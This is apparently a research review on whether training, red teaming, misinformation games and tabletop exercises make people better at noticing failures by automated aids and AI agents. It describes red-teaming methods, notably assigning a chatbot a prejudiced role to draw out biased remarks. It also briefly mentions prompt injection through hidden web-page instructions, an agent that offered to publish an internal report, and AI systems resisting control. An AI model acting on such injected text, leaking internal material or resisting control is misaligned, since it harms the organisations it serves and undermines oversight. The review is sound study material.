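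The Berlin group had already done roughly the reverse experiment. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave some trainees an aid that raised every alarm but sometimes named the wrong fault. According to Bahner and colleagues, these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. But when no alarm was on, they looked at the readings no more than the others did. This second finding came from an exploratory analysis and would be weak evidence by itself, but the 2008 experiment was designed to test the same idea and found the matching pattern.

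A further report by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008 also found that people who had practised with wrong diagnoses relied less on the aid, but the experiment is so similar to the 2006 one that it is safer not to count it as separate confirmation. In a later experiment by another team, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process, each with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, those who had trained with the aid that missed faults relied very heavily on the aid's diagnosis when it was wrong.

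These results make sense from the operator's point of view. Someone who has seen the aid fail to raise an alarm twice, but give a correct diagnosis whenever it did raise one, has learned that its silence is unreliable and its diagnoses are good. Bahner and colleagues think operators should make this distinction, because trust should match how reliable each function is. But a training session is a small and perhaps misleading sample of what the machine will do later. An overseer who sees only destructive commands in an exercise could reasonably conclude that uploads are fine.

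### Does distrust spread?

An older experiment gave reason to expect the opposite. In a 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators ran a simulated pasteurising plant and rated how much they trusted its automation. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. If the same were true in the Berlin simulation, where one aid provides both the alarm and the diagnosis, people who had seen it miss faults should have doubted its diagnoses as well.

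*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) calls the two possibilities component-specific and system-wide trust. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may stop trusting only the cruise control, or may also doubt the car's other automated systems. Research on airline passengers found the system-wide pattern. When one automated part of an aircraft failed, people distrusted other parts that had no logical connection with it. However, passengers cannot inspect any of those parts and rely mostly on general impressions, whereas the Berlin students had hours of experience with each function and could check it themselves.

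The pasteuriser experiment has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an open-science organisation's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's work, by Lee and colleagues in 2021. The patterns in the new data did not match the original ones. The entry doesn't say which findings this affects, so it lowers confidence in the experiment as a whole without settling whether distrust spreads.

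Even if distrust spreads, an organisation would still need to know whether it changes what people do. Muir and Moray's finding about the spread concerned trust, while the Berlin researchers recorded which readings people looked at. Someone can trust AI less in general after an exercise and still check only for the failures they practised. A questionnaire after the exercise would then show a broad effect even though behaviour had changed only narrowly.

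### How long one failure is remembered

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes it as one of the main findings of research on how people adjust their trust that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the more errors participants saw a generative AI tool make, the less they were willing to pay for it.

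Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how long the effect of one failure lasts. They gave 88 engineering students the spacecraft simulation with a more automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, and the researchers recorded which students followed it.

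Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over those 20 diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify each one, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference did not shrink as their trust returned. So people can regain trust in a machine and still keep checking it.

The number of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis gives a less comfortable picture.

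| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, one earlier failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, a statistically significant difference. But nearly all of the benefit came from the students who had seen the failure only five diagnoses earlier. After 20 correct diagnoses, the number of students who erred differed by only one between the two groups. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students kept checking more thoroughly after a failure and that this reduced their risk of error. They measured checking over time in the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, though, where the earlier failure made almost no difference to the errors. There were too few errors to tell whether the benefit faded or lasted.

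"Lasted" here means about two hours. The experiment with 45 people is more informative about longer periods because its test came a week after training. The different kinds of training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. This gives no reason to expect that one bad experience in a workshop will keep people careful for a year, though it does not prove that everyone went back to checking equally little, since trust can change without a matching change in checking.

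### Looking without seeing

The click records also show that more checking doesn't prevent every error. Of the 11 students in the 88-person experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still accepted its diagnosis.

The researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not describe the readings correctly. Three reported that the flow of nitrogen was normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, just four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

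The same problem appeared in an earlier, larger experiment in the same paper, with 56 students. Of the 14 who worked without an aid, 13 identified one fault correctly. The other 42 had an aid that misdiagnosed this fault after a long run of correct diagnoses, and 18 of them accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had looked at all the necessary information. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

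The researchers had told all these students to verify every diagnosis, and many had evidently turned this into a routine that no longer required much thought. The same can happen to a developer who opens the list of changed files before each approval. Even if an exercise has taught people to open the list and a log confirms that they did, the failure can still go unnoticed. It might help to have people state what they expect to find before they look, or report what they found afterwards, but these experiments tested neither method.

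### How far the Berlin results reach

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, seems to contradict the more hopeful results. Besides its verdict on training and instructions, it concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The findings are compatible if "simple practice" means more hours with a machine that nearly always works, which would give people little reason to check it. Seeing failures can also reduce a bias without preventing it. In the 2008 experiment, people who had seen the aid miss faults still overlooked 18% of later ones. Manzey's 2012 paper suggests that designers of training take practical experience of failures into account.

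According to the review, complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. If so, training has to counteract the operator's daily working conditions, and giving operators fewer other tasks may be at least as effective.

Because the samples are small, the true rates are uncertain. Two of the 11 people with that training overlooked a fault, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. In the warned group, 8 of 10 did, which is consistent with about 44% to 97%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that seeing failures helped, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

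Comparing the Berlin experiments suggests the same caution. Among students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, about 74% followed its first wrong one in one experiment, 43% in another and 20% in a third. All were engineering students in the same laboratory, working on versions of the same task. The third group had more practice at diagnosing faults by hand. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of that experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that students had to pass a 45-minute test of this skill before they could take part. Knowing the underlying work well may protect people from a machine's mistakes as much as seeing those mistakes does. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and none compared training in the work itself with training that exposes people to the machine's mistakes.

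The students also had the usual advantages of a simulator test. In the 2008 experiment, a fault occurred about every seven minutes, and the aid failed on three of the 14 faults. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency at work can build up over months or years, so the positive results could easily be weaker in a real job. The failure to transfer is harder to dismiss, because people who did not apply their caution to another function within two hours seem unlikely to do so after months of routine work.

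Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. This is easy for a spacecraft aid with two functions. But a coding agent searches, writes, runs commands, summarises documents and reports on its own progress, and it can fail at each of these in ways nobody has listed. Trainers would have to choose a manageable number of failures to represent the rest.

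Researchers in automation have begun to work on such lists. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme by Skraaning and Jamieson that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, to help trainers design scenarios. They also propose a second classification to complement it. A good classification would save trainers effort by letting them pick one or two failures from each class, but only if practice with one failure helps people catch others in its class. The Berlin experiments suggest that the classes may have to be narrow, because people had to learn separately that the same aid, on the same screen, could miss faults and could give wrong diagnoses.

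## Does red teaming make the red teamer better at noticing failures?

In the Berlin experiments, trainees waited for failures that the researchers had programmed into the aid. Red teamers cause the failures themselves. This might teach them more, because working out how to make a system fail may also show them why it fails. Pilots who flew into a stall themselves, for example, seemed somewhat better at telling a stall from harmless shaking. But overseeing a system is a different job from attacking it, and practice at attacking may not help much.

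### From instructions to report

A red-teaming session usually starts with written instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises in which people attacked the AI. Instructions for people typically open with the objective and may also suggest topics and list forbidden actions. Some contain little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others name one risk and define each of its types. The exercises last from thirty minutes to two weeks.

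Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, describe one kind of session in detail. Twenty South Koreans tried to get chatbots to make prejudiced remarks about people who had studied at universities outside Seoul, as they themselves had. The session went as follows:

1. In a 20-minute introduction, participants learned about bias in AI and how to record their attacks. They also received optional templates, one of which told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character.
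2. For 45 minutes, they wrote prompts and kept pressing the chatbot, with an average of 6.7 exchanges per attack.
3. They saved each conversation, marked the decisive passage, rated how clearly the chatbot had broken the rule and explained their rating.

Professional red teamers also report what they find. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One starts the day by reading about new threats, then plans tests with colleagues, simulates attacks, analyses the results and sends other departments a report with suggested improvements.

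The Korean participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Their early attempts often stalled, but most improved quickly after their first success, often by reusing a prompt that had worked and changing its characters. So people can get better at attacking within 45 minutes, but an overseer's work differs from an attacker's at almost every step.

| | Red teamer | Overseer |
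|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the system fail | Get useful work done safely |
| Usual cause of a failure | The red teamer's own prompt | Something in an ordinary task |
| Expectation | A certain kind of failure, soon | Nothing unusual |
| Frequency of failures | 52 in 82 attempts in the Korean study | A few among many normal actions |
| After a failure | The red teamer sees the result at once | The overseer may never learn of it |

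Red teamers rarely have to decide whether anything is wrong, as an overseer does, because they already know what they were trying to provoke and only have to check whether they got it. The closest they come to oversight is rating the result of each attack, particularly when the reply is ambiguous. But participants in the Korean study made these ratings themselves, and nobody told them whether they were right. They quickly saw that the chatbot had replied, which is much less informative than the feedback X-ray screeners get after every image.

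Red teamers also see little normal output. Even when an attack fails, they see how the system responds to provocation, which may be very different from how it behaves in ordinary use. Their practice resembles that of the novice baggage screeners who studied only threats. Those screeners were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than novices who had also studied harmless items.

Red teamers may also learn to look for clues in the prompt, even though some failures don't start with a suspicious prompt. The most common method in the Korean study was to give the chatbot a prejudiced role to play, which worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Someone who has used this method may well recognise such a prompt when another person writes it. That would help an overseer whose agent reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, but not with the agent that offered to publish an internal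 report, because nobody had tried to trick it.

### The instructions limit what people practise

A red teamer's experience of a system also depends on what the instructions ask for. Feffer and colleagues tested this with AI agents as the attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises for people and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. The agents used these to attack five AI models, and another model judged the 20,812 usable replies.

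Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%).

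The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm. The researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions independently, so other differences between the five original sets of instructions could explain these results. The study also had no human participants, who might respond differently to the same wording.

Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that red teamers get a balanced picture of a system's failures. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of some kind can reflect the instructions red teamers were given as well as the model. Someone who spends a day looking for dangerous medical advice and finds little else wrong has learned almost nothing about whether the system leaks private data, but may feel that they know the system well. Worked examples may help people produce more failures, but they could also make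 the picture less balanced, since the people who had read about the general and the fortress proposed fewer alternative treatments for the tumour.

Professional red teamers face similar limits. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked at a large social media platform, on a system that wrote comments under users' posts. The four team members each monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the assigned words. If a harmful comment contained none of those words, this routine would not have prepared them to notice it.

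Managers can also cut an exercise short. An interviewee at an outsourcing firm had got a system to produce false reports of weather disasters. The firm's leadership at first thought the reports might be useful for promotion, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the interviewee explained, referring to the group that defends the system. The practice people get therefore depends partly on how many failures their employer lets them find.

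### Finding flaws and educating people

Most claims for red teaming are about the system under attack. Ren and colleagues write that government agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have adopted it to make AI safer. In the position paper *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), red teaming is meant to help "to identify real-world failures", and ordinary use of the system can then show how widespread they are.

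Red teaming used to focus more on how people think. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army taught officers to challenge assumptions and consider other points of view. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed this "critical thinking exercise" to a search for flaws in models. They propose that managers, lawyers and other non-technical staff take part, starting before the system is built, and ask what could make it fail in real conditions.

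This broader kind of red teaming is more likely to educate people, because someone who asks "what are we taking for granted?" about many different plans is practising a question that also applies to new ones. The statistics students who recognised luck in a baseball player's first season had learned a rule in a similar way. But Majumdar and colleagues base their argument for the approach on history and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't measure whether it makes people notice more.

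Kim and colleagues suggest that red teaming may help teach people to be critical of AI. They report that red teamers described gaining confidence in handling AI, "further enhancing their vigilance".

Cybersecurity would be a natural place to test whether attacking systems makes people better at defending them. Majumdar and colleagues mention purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to find vulnerabilities and improve the organisation's response. Both improvements are worthwhile, but a team can make them without its defenders noticing more attacks. In several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same people attacked the system and proposed repairs. They have to work out why an attack succeeded, so they may learn more than people who only collect successful attacks. Testing whether they also detect more attacks would require comparing them with defenders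 who had spent the same time studying normal and malicious activity.

### What the Korean red teamers learned

Kim and colleagues recruited people who had experienced the prejudice themselves, because they can recognise subtle forms of it that others overlook. The researchers excluded people whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, then chose 20 of the 117 who had expressed interest. Participants filled in questionnaires about their distress, emotions, self-esteem and view of their own group before and after the 45 minutes of attacks. The researchers interviewed them for 30 to 60 minutes after a break.

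In the interviews, many participants said the session had made the risks of AI concrete for them. Most had known little beyond news reports about AI systems making things up, and were surprised by how readily the chatbots produced insults. One had come to trust AI because it had become more accurate at finding research papers, and said the session reminded them that it isn't always right. Another suggested making red teaming compulsory in schools.

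These reports of greater awareness are believable, but the study did not test whether participants later detected more biased or false answers, in the laboratory or in their own use of AI. It also had no control group or follow-up. Many participants had joined because they wanted to learn about AI's hidden dangers, and the researchers who interviewed them had just explained those dangers. Some of what participants said may therefore reflect what they had expected to learn.

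Some participants became less critical of what the chatbots said. They took the prejudiced replies as society's honest opinion, because the models had learned from so much human writing, and wondered whether the insults were true. One participant said it felt as though the whole world was speaking. So people can deliberately provoke a false or unfair answer and still find it convincing, which would make them less vigilant as overseers.

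The questionnaires also showed harm. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, with effect sizes of 1.08 and 1.00 standard deviations. Participants became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (0.71) and thought less of their group (0.47), although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended further support for five of the 20 participants, whose worrying reactions included a pounding heart, shame and the feeling that personal achievement was out of reach.

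Most red teaming would not hurt people this way, since a developer who tricks an agent into deleting test files has no personal stake in the result. But the Korean participants' personal stake also helped make the risk vivid to them, so less painful exercises may produce less of the awareness they described.

### Learning to resist misinformation by producing it

Researchers have tested a similar idea much more thoroughly with games about misinformation. In *Bad News*, a free browser game played more than a million times, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques, including impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three techniques for spreading falsehoods about COVID-19.

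The designers compare the games to a vaccine. A small, harmless dose of misinformation is supposed to make people resistant to the real thing. Because the same techniques appear in stories on many subjects, this resistance should also work against falsehoods the player has never seen. An AI exercise that aims to prepare people for new failures relies on a similar hope.

The analogy favours red teaming in one respect, because players produce misinformation and must later recognise misinformation. An AI red teamer writes prompts, while an overseer has to recognise the system's harmful actions. If producing misinformation did not help people detect it, there would be less reason to expect red teaming to help overseers.

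In a 2019 study by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, more than 14,000 volunteers rated the reliability of five news items before and after playing *Bad News*. Their ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while their ratings of the two true items changed by no more than 0.04. Several later studies also found that players trusted false news less after the game. Some of these studies also collected ratings of true news, but left them out of the main analysis or did not report them.

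Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on the two games to separate skill from suspicion. They measured skill by the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, rather than by d'. This area is roughly the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true story as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They measured suspicion on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean people are readier to call any story false.

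| Study | People | Skill, before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | 102 in the control group | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 | 58 players | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | 60 in the control group | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
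| | 235 in the control group | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In all four studies, players became more suspicious. Their skill hardly changed in the 2020 and 2021 tests of *Bad News*. It rose in the *Go Viral!* study, but almost as much in the control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mostly make people more likely to call news false, including true news.

The 2019 study seems to be an exception because skill also rose, but greater suspicion could have produced the same result. Its false stories were invented for the study, while its true ones had been so widely reported that many players would already have known them. Players who became more suspicious would still believe the true stories and mainly doubt the invented ones, which would look like better judgement. Even a test of AI overseers that measures skill separately from suspicion could mislead in this way if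 all its harmless actions were obviously harmless, such as listing the files in a folder.

The choice of stories can create a false benefit in another way. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that the game could seem to work if people found the false stories believable and the true ones doubtful before playing. General suspicion would then lower their belief in the false stories more, because that belief started higher.

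### The dispute over what players learn

In an Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues, 1,002 people became clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may just have been easier.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian nationals and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them. The skill score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change significantly either. Those who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so an easier second set is not enough to explain the difference between the studies. The new study had enough people to detect an effect of 0.30, but could easily have missed a much smaller one.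 Each test in both studies also used two true headlines and six false ones, and two is very few for measuring how well someone recognises true news.

The newest signal-detection meta-analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and short videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them generally more suspicious. This kind of result would support a claim that vigilance transfers. Leaving aside the large 2019 sample, it also comes from far more people than the earlier reanalysis of the individual studies.

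Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the combined evidence from 33 experiments fairly convincing, but notes that they all came from the same extended research group, which includes leading supporters of the method. Combining the experiments would not remove a flaw they all shared. For instance, the false stories might all have contained unusually clear signs of manipulation, so people could have learned to recognise those signs without getting any better at judging the misinformation they meet elsewhere. Stafford also cites an independent study from 2024 in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

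The two sides disagree less about skill than their conclusions suggest. Seabrooke and colleagues list the *Bad News* experiments that allow this kind of analysis. Several found a statistically significant gain in skill, but apart from the Indian study, every gain was below 0.2 standard deviations. A meta-analysis of 37,025 people can detect gains that a study of 150 would miss. A small real improvement is therefore plausible, though it would be hard to notice in any one player.

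The reanalysis found suspicion in study after study, but the meta-analysis did not find it overall. Differences in the news items might explain this disagreement. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports two large experiments by supporters of the method. Trust in real news fell slightly in the first experiment. In the second, it fell with one set of news items and rose with the other. An organisation that tests an exercise with a single set of AI outputs could get either result by chance.

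Even if the supporters are right, playing the attacker may not be what helps. The videos also worked, and their viewers don't produce any misinformation. Most control groups played Tetris or did nothing, so they saw no misinformation and learned no techniques. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest comparing *Bad News* with a game that has the same material but no training in spotting false news. Researchers could also isolate the benefit of attacking by teaching a control group about the same techniques without having them play the attacker. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a developer learns more from an afternoon of red teaming than from an hour reading other people's successful attacks.

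### What seems to help people tell the difference

Seabrooke and colleagues offer several reasons why *Bad News* might not improve people's judgement. The game teaches players a lot about false news but little about true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches, such as polarised coverage, can also appear in reputable newspapers. And people who judge headlines fairly well often say they rely on intuition, so a list of explicit rules may not add much.

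All three reasons could apply to red teaming, which also shows people little normal behaviour. Many warning signs, such as a command that deletes files, also occur in harmless work. An experienced developer may sense that a proposed change is odd before they can say why, probably because they have seen many ordinary changes.

Feedback on a mix of true and false cases may help. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which 2,558 people played *Bad News* and some then did exercises with feedback. Skill rose by 0.06 standard deviations in the feedback group and did not rise significantly in the other. Both groups became more suspicious, by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it. The gain in skill is too small to matter much in practice, but the smaller rise in suspicion is more useful because it means fewer false alarms.

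An organisation could easily extend a red-teaming session to include something similar. After the attacks, participants would judge a series of outputs, most of them normal, and learn after each one whether they were right.

People can also learn the techniques without playing the attacker. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings. The fullest briefing explained 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and let people practise recognising them in three claims, with feedback. It also included a reminder that a claim can use one of these strategies and still be true. Everyone then rated 20 claims, 13 of which were false.

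The average gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points larger with the full briefing than with no briefing, on a scale from 1 to 7, but this difference was not significant. The gap was 0.42 points larger for claims on subjects people found unfamiliar, and only 0.04 points larger for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was practically the same in all five groups, so greater suspicion of claims in general does not explain the improvement on unfamiliar subjects.

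That improvement is encouraging for AI oversight, because overseers often have to judge work on subjects they don't know well. The estimate is uncertain, though, with plausible values from 0.03 to 0.80 points. People also rated the claims soon after the briefing, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit lasts.

The reminder may matter more than it seems. Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models that were role-playing American adults and judging claims. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at separating true claims from false ones when given the list of strategies without the reminder, because it rated true claims as less believable. With the reminder, it became much better than it had been without any briefing. The people in the experiment did not lose belief in true claims even without the reminder, but a trainer can add it in one sentence. For example,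 a developer who has spent an afternoon getting an agent to delete things could be told that most delete commands are harmless.

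## Do tabletop exercises train people to detect a crisis or only to respond to one?

Participants in a tabletop exercise usually only talk about the AI system, whereas red teamers work with it directly. Whether the participants get any practice at noticing a failure therefore depends mostly on how far the invented incident has progressed when the exercise begins.

Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, describe the usual format for IT and security staff. Participants play roles such as chief security officer, and a facilitator moves the story along with "injects", which are prewritten messages such as an email or a news article. Most exercises last between a few hours and a day. One about the coding agent that offered to publish an internal report might go like this:

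1. The facilitator explains the scenario, in which a company's agents can read internal documents, and hands out the roles of developer, security chief, lawyer and press officer.
2. The first inject arrives. A customer has found one of the company's internal reports on a public code-sharing site.
3. The group discusses who should take the report down, whether to pause all the agents and whom to inform.
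4. More injects follow. A journalist asks for a comment, and an engineer finds two more published files.
5. At the end, the facilitator and the participants review their decisions and list the gaps in the company's plan.

In this story, an invented customer notices the leak, and every inject alerts the participants to a real problem. They never have to find one leak among a day's ordinary uploads, so they can't miss it or raise a false alarm about something harmless. An exercise like this does not measure their sensitivity (d') or give them feedback that could improve it.

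Participants get some practice at sorting information. According to Vykopal and colleagues, these exercises deliberately overwhelm people with messages to imitate the stress of an emergency, so a team has to pick out the ones that matter. But everyone knows there is a crisis, and the designer has usually made it neater than a real one. Svante Edzén, in a 2014 paper that their review covers, objected to this and proposed that participants bring their own unsolved problems and make sense of them during the exercise. That would be better practice at working out what has gone wrong, but participants would still know from the start that something had gone wrong.

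### What AI exercises rehearse

Publicly described AI exercises also tend to start after someone has discovered the problem. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In the story, a data scientist finds that a deepfake detection tool is biased, just when people are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The participants have to decide what to do next, but they don't have to detect the bias themselves, as an overseer would.

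The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reports that more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a scenario in which hackers got past an AI agent that defended an organisation's email. The exercise included the question of how participants would first detect an AI incident, which is useful because it may reveal that nobody looks at the relevant logs. But participants who answer it only describe how they would detect an incident and do not practise detecting one.

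CISA's AI tabletop exercises can achieve all their stated aims without making any participant better at noticing failures. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists several: finding opportunities to share information, examining companies' response procedures, and improving plans and cooperation. A second exercise tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. In FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, an official adds the goal of a common vocabulary for new and experienced AI companies.

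AI companies have rehearsed even later stages of a crisis. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or power and water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, who would be under pressure to act after such an event. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. In these scenarios, the public already knows that something terrible has happened, though the companies may well run other exercises on spotting trouble early.

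Some written plans that future exercises could draw on have the same gap. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its framework divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery. The paper describes detection as critical but leaves detection and verification out of scope.

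Gruetzemacher argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. This is plausible for the automatic "circuit breakers" that the framework recommends for accidents, which resemble the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Nobody has to recognise the crisis for a circuit breaker to work, although someone must have chosen a suitable trigger beforehand. The argument is less plausible for an AI system that resists control, where the framework proposes deliberate, escalating steps that range from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and power supplies. Officials are unlikely to cut off a region's electricity before they are convinced that the threat is real. A trainer who bases a scenario on the framework would have to add the period when officials are still unsure.

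It also matters whether the scenario involves an attacker. Brennen's presentation includes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. CISA's scenario, however, was about hackers, and the catastrophe that the AI executives expect is most likely a cyberattack. The incidents in the analysis came before today's agents, and attacks may be less likely to become public, so the 95% figure is no guide to future risks. Still, a group that only discusses attacks gets little practice thinking about an agent that causes harm while trying to finish an ordinary task.

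### Deciding whether it is a crisis

One series of AI exercises came closer to detection. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions that the research institute RAND Europe and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

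The officials did not have to discover the attacks, but they had to judge when the attacks amounted to a national crisis rather than a routine problem. They had no agreed triggers for this decision, and Shamir and colleagues found that participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer told them.

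One priority that emerged was to agree on thresholds in advance. In signal detection terms, this fixes the criterion before the pressure starts. A government might decide, for example, that simultaneous attacks on three hospitals count as a national emergency. This could save hours and keep ministers from demanding ever more evidence to avoid an embarrassing truth. The scenario made that tempting, because acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

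However, a threshold doesn't make it easier to distinguish a crisis from a temporary rise in ordinary incidents. Officials need better evidence for that, such as the independent technical assessments that participants also wanted. A threshold also covers only the events its designers thought to count. A threshold for attacks on hospitals would not be triggered by an AI system that gave hospitals wrong advice without obvious signs of failure.

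Shamir and colleagues therefore make a good case that the exercises exposed a weakness in how governments recognise an AI crisis, but they did not test whether the officials who took part would recognise the next one sooner.

### What studies of exercises have measured

Hospitals and public health agencies have used tabletop exercises for much longer than AI companies have. Researchers have studied how these exercises affect confidence, knowledge, performance in an exercise and, occasionally, the response to a real event.

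In the simplest evaluations, researchers ask participants how they feel. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* did this after national tabletop exercises in several countries. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* also tested what doctors in training knew before and after the exercise. A review by Delbene, Mezini and colleagues (2026), *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, includes an Iranian study of 74 nurses. Half had eight hours of lectures, and the other half had the same lectures plus a two-hour tabletop exercise about an earthquake.

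Other researchers have scored what people do during an exercise. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, scored hospitals in a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials and compared each hospital's score with the number of exercises it had done in the previous three years. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, followed 23 teams, mostly of students, through computer-based exercises lasting about 90 minutes.

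| Participants | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in the Cook Islands and Mongolia | Confidence | Over 85% felt better prepared |
| Doctors in training | Confidence | Rose from 2 to 4 out of 5 |
| The same group of doctors | Knowledge | 63% before, 64% after |
| Iranian nurses | Scores for knowledge, attitude and performance | Higher with the tabletop exercise, including a month later |
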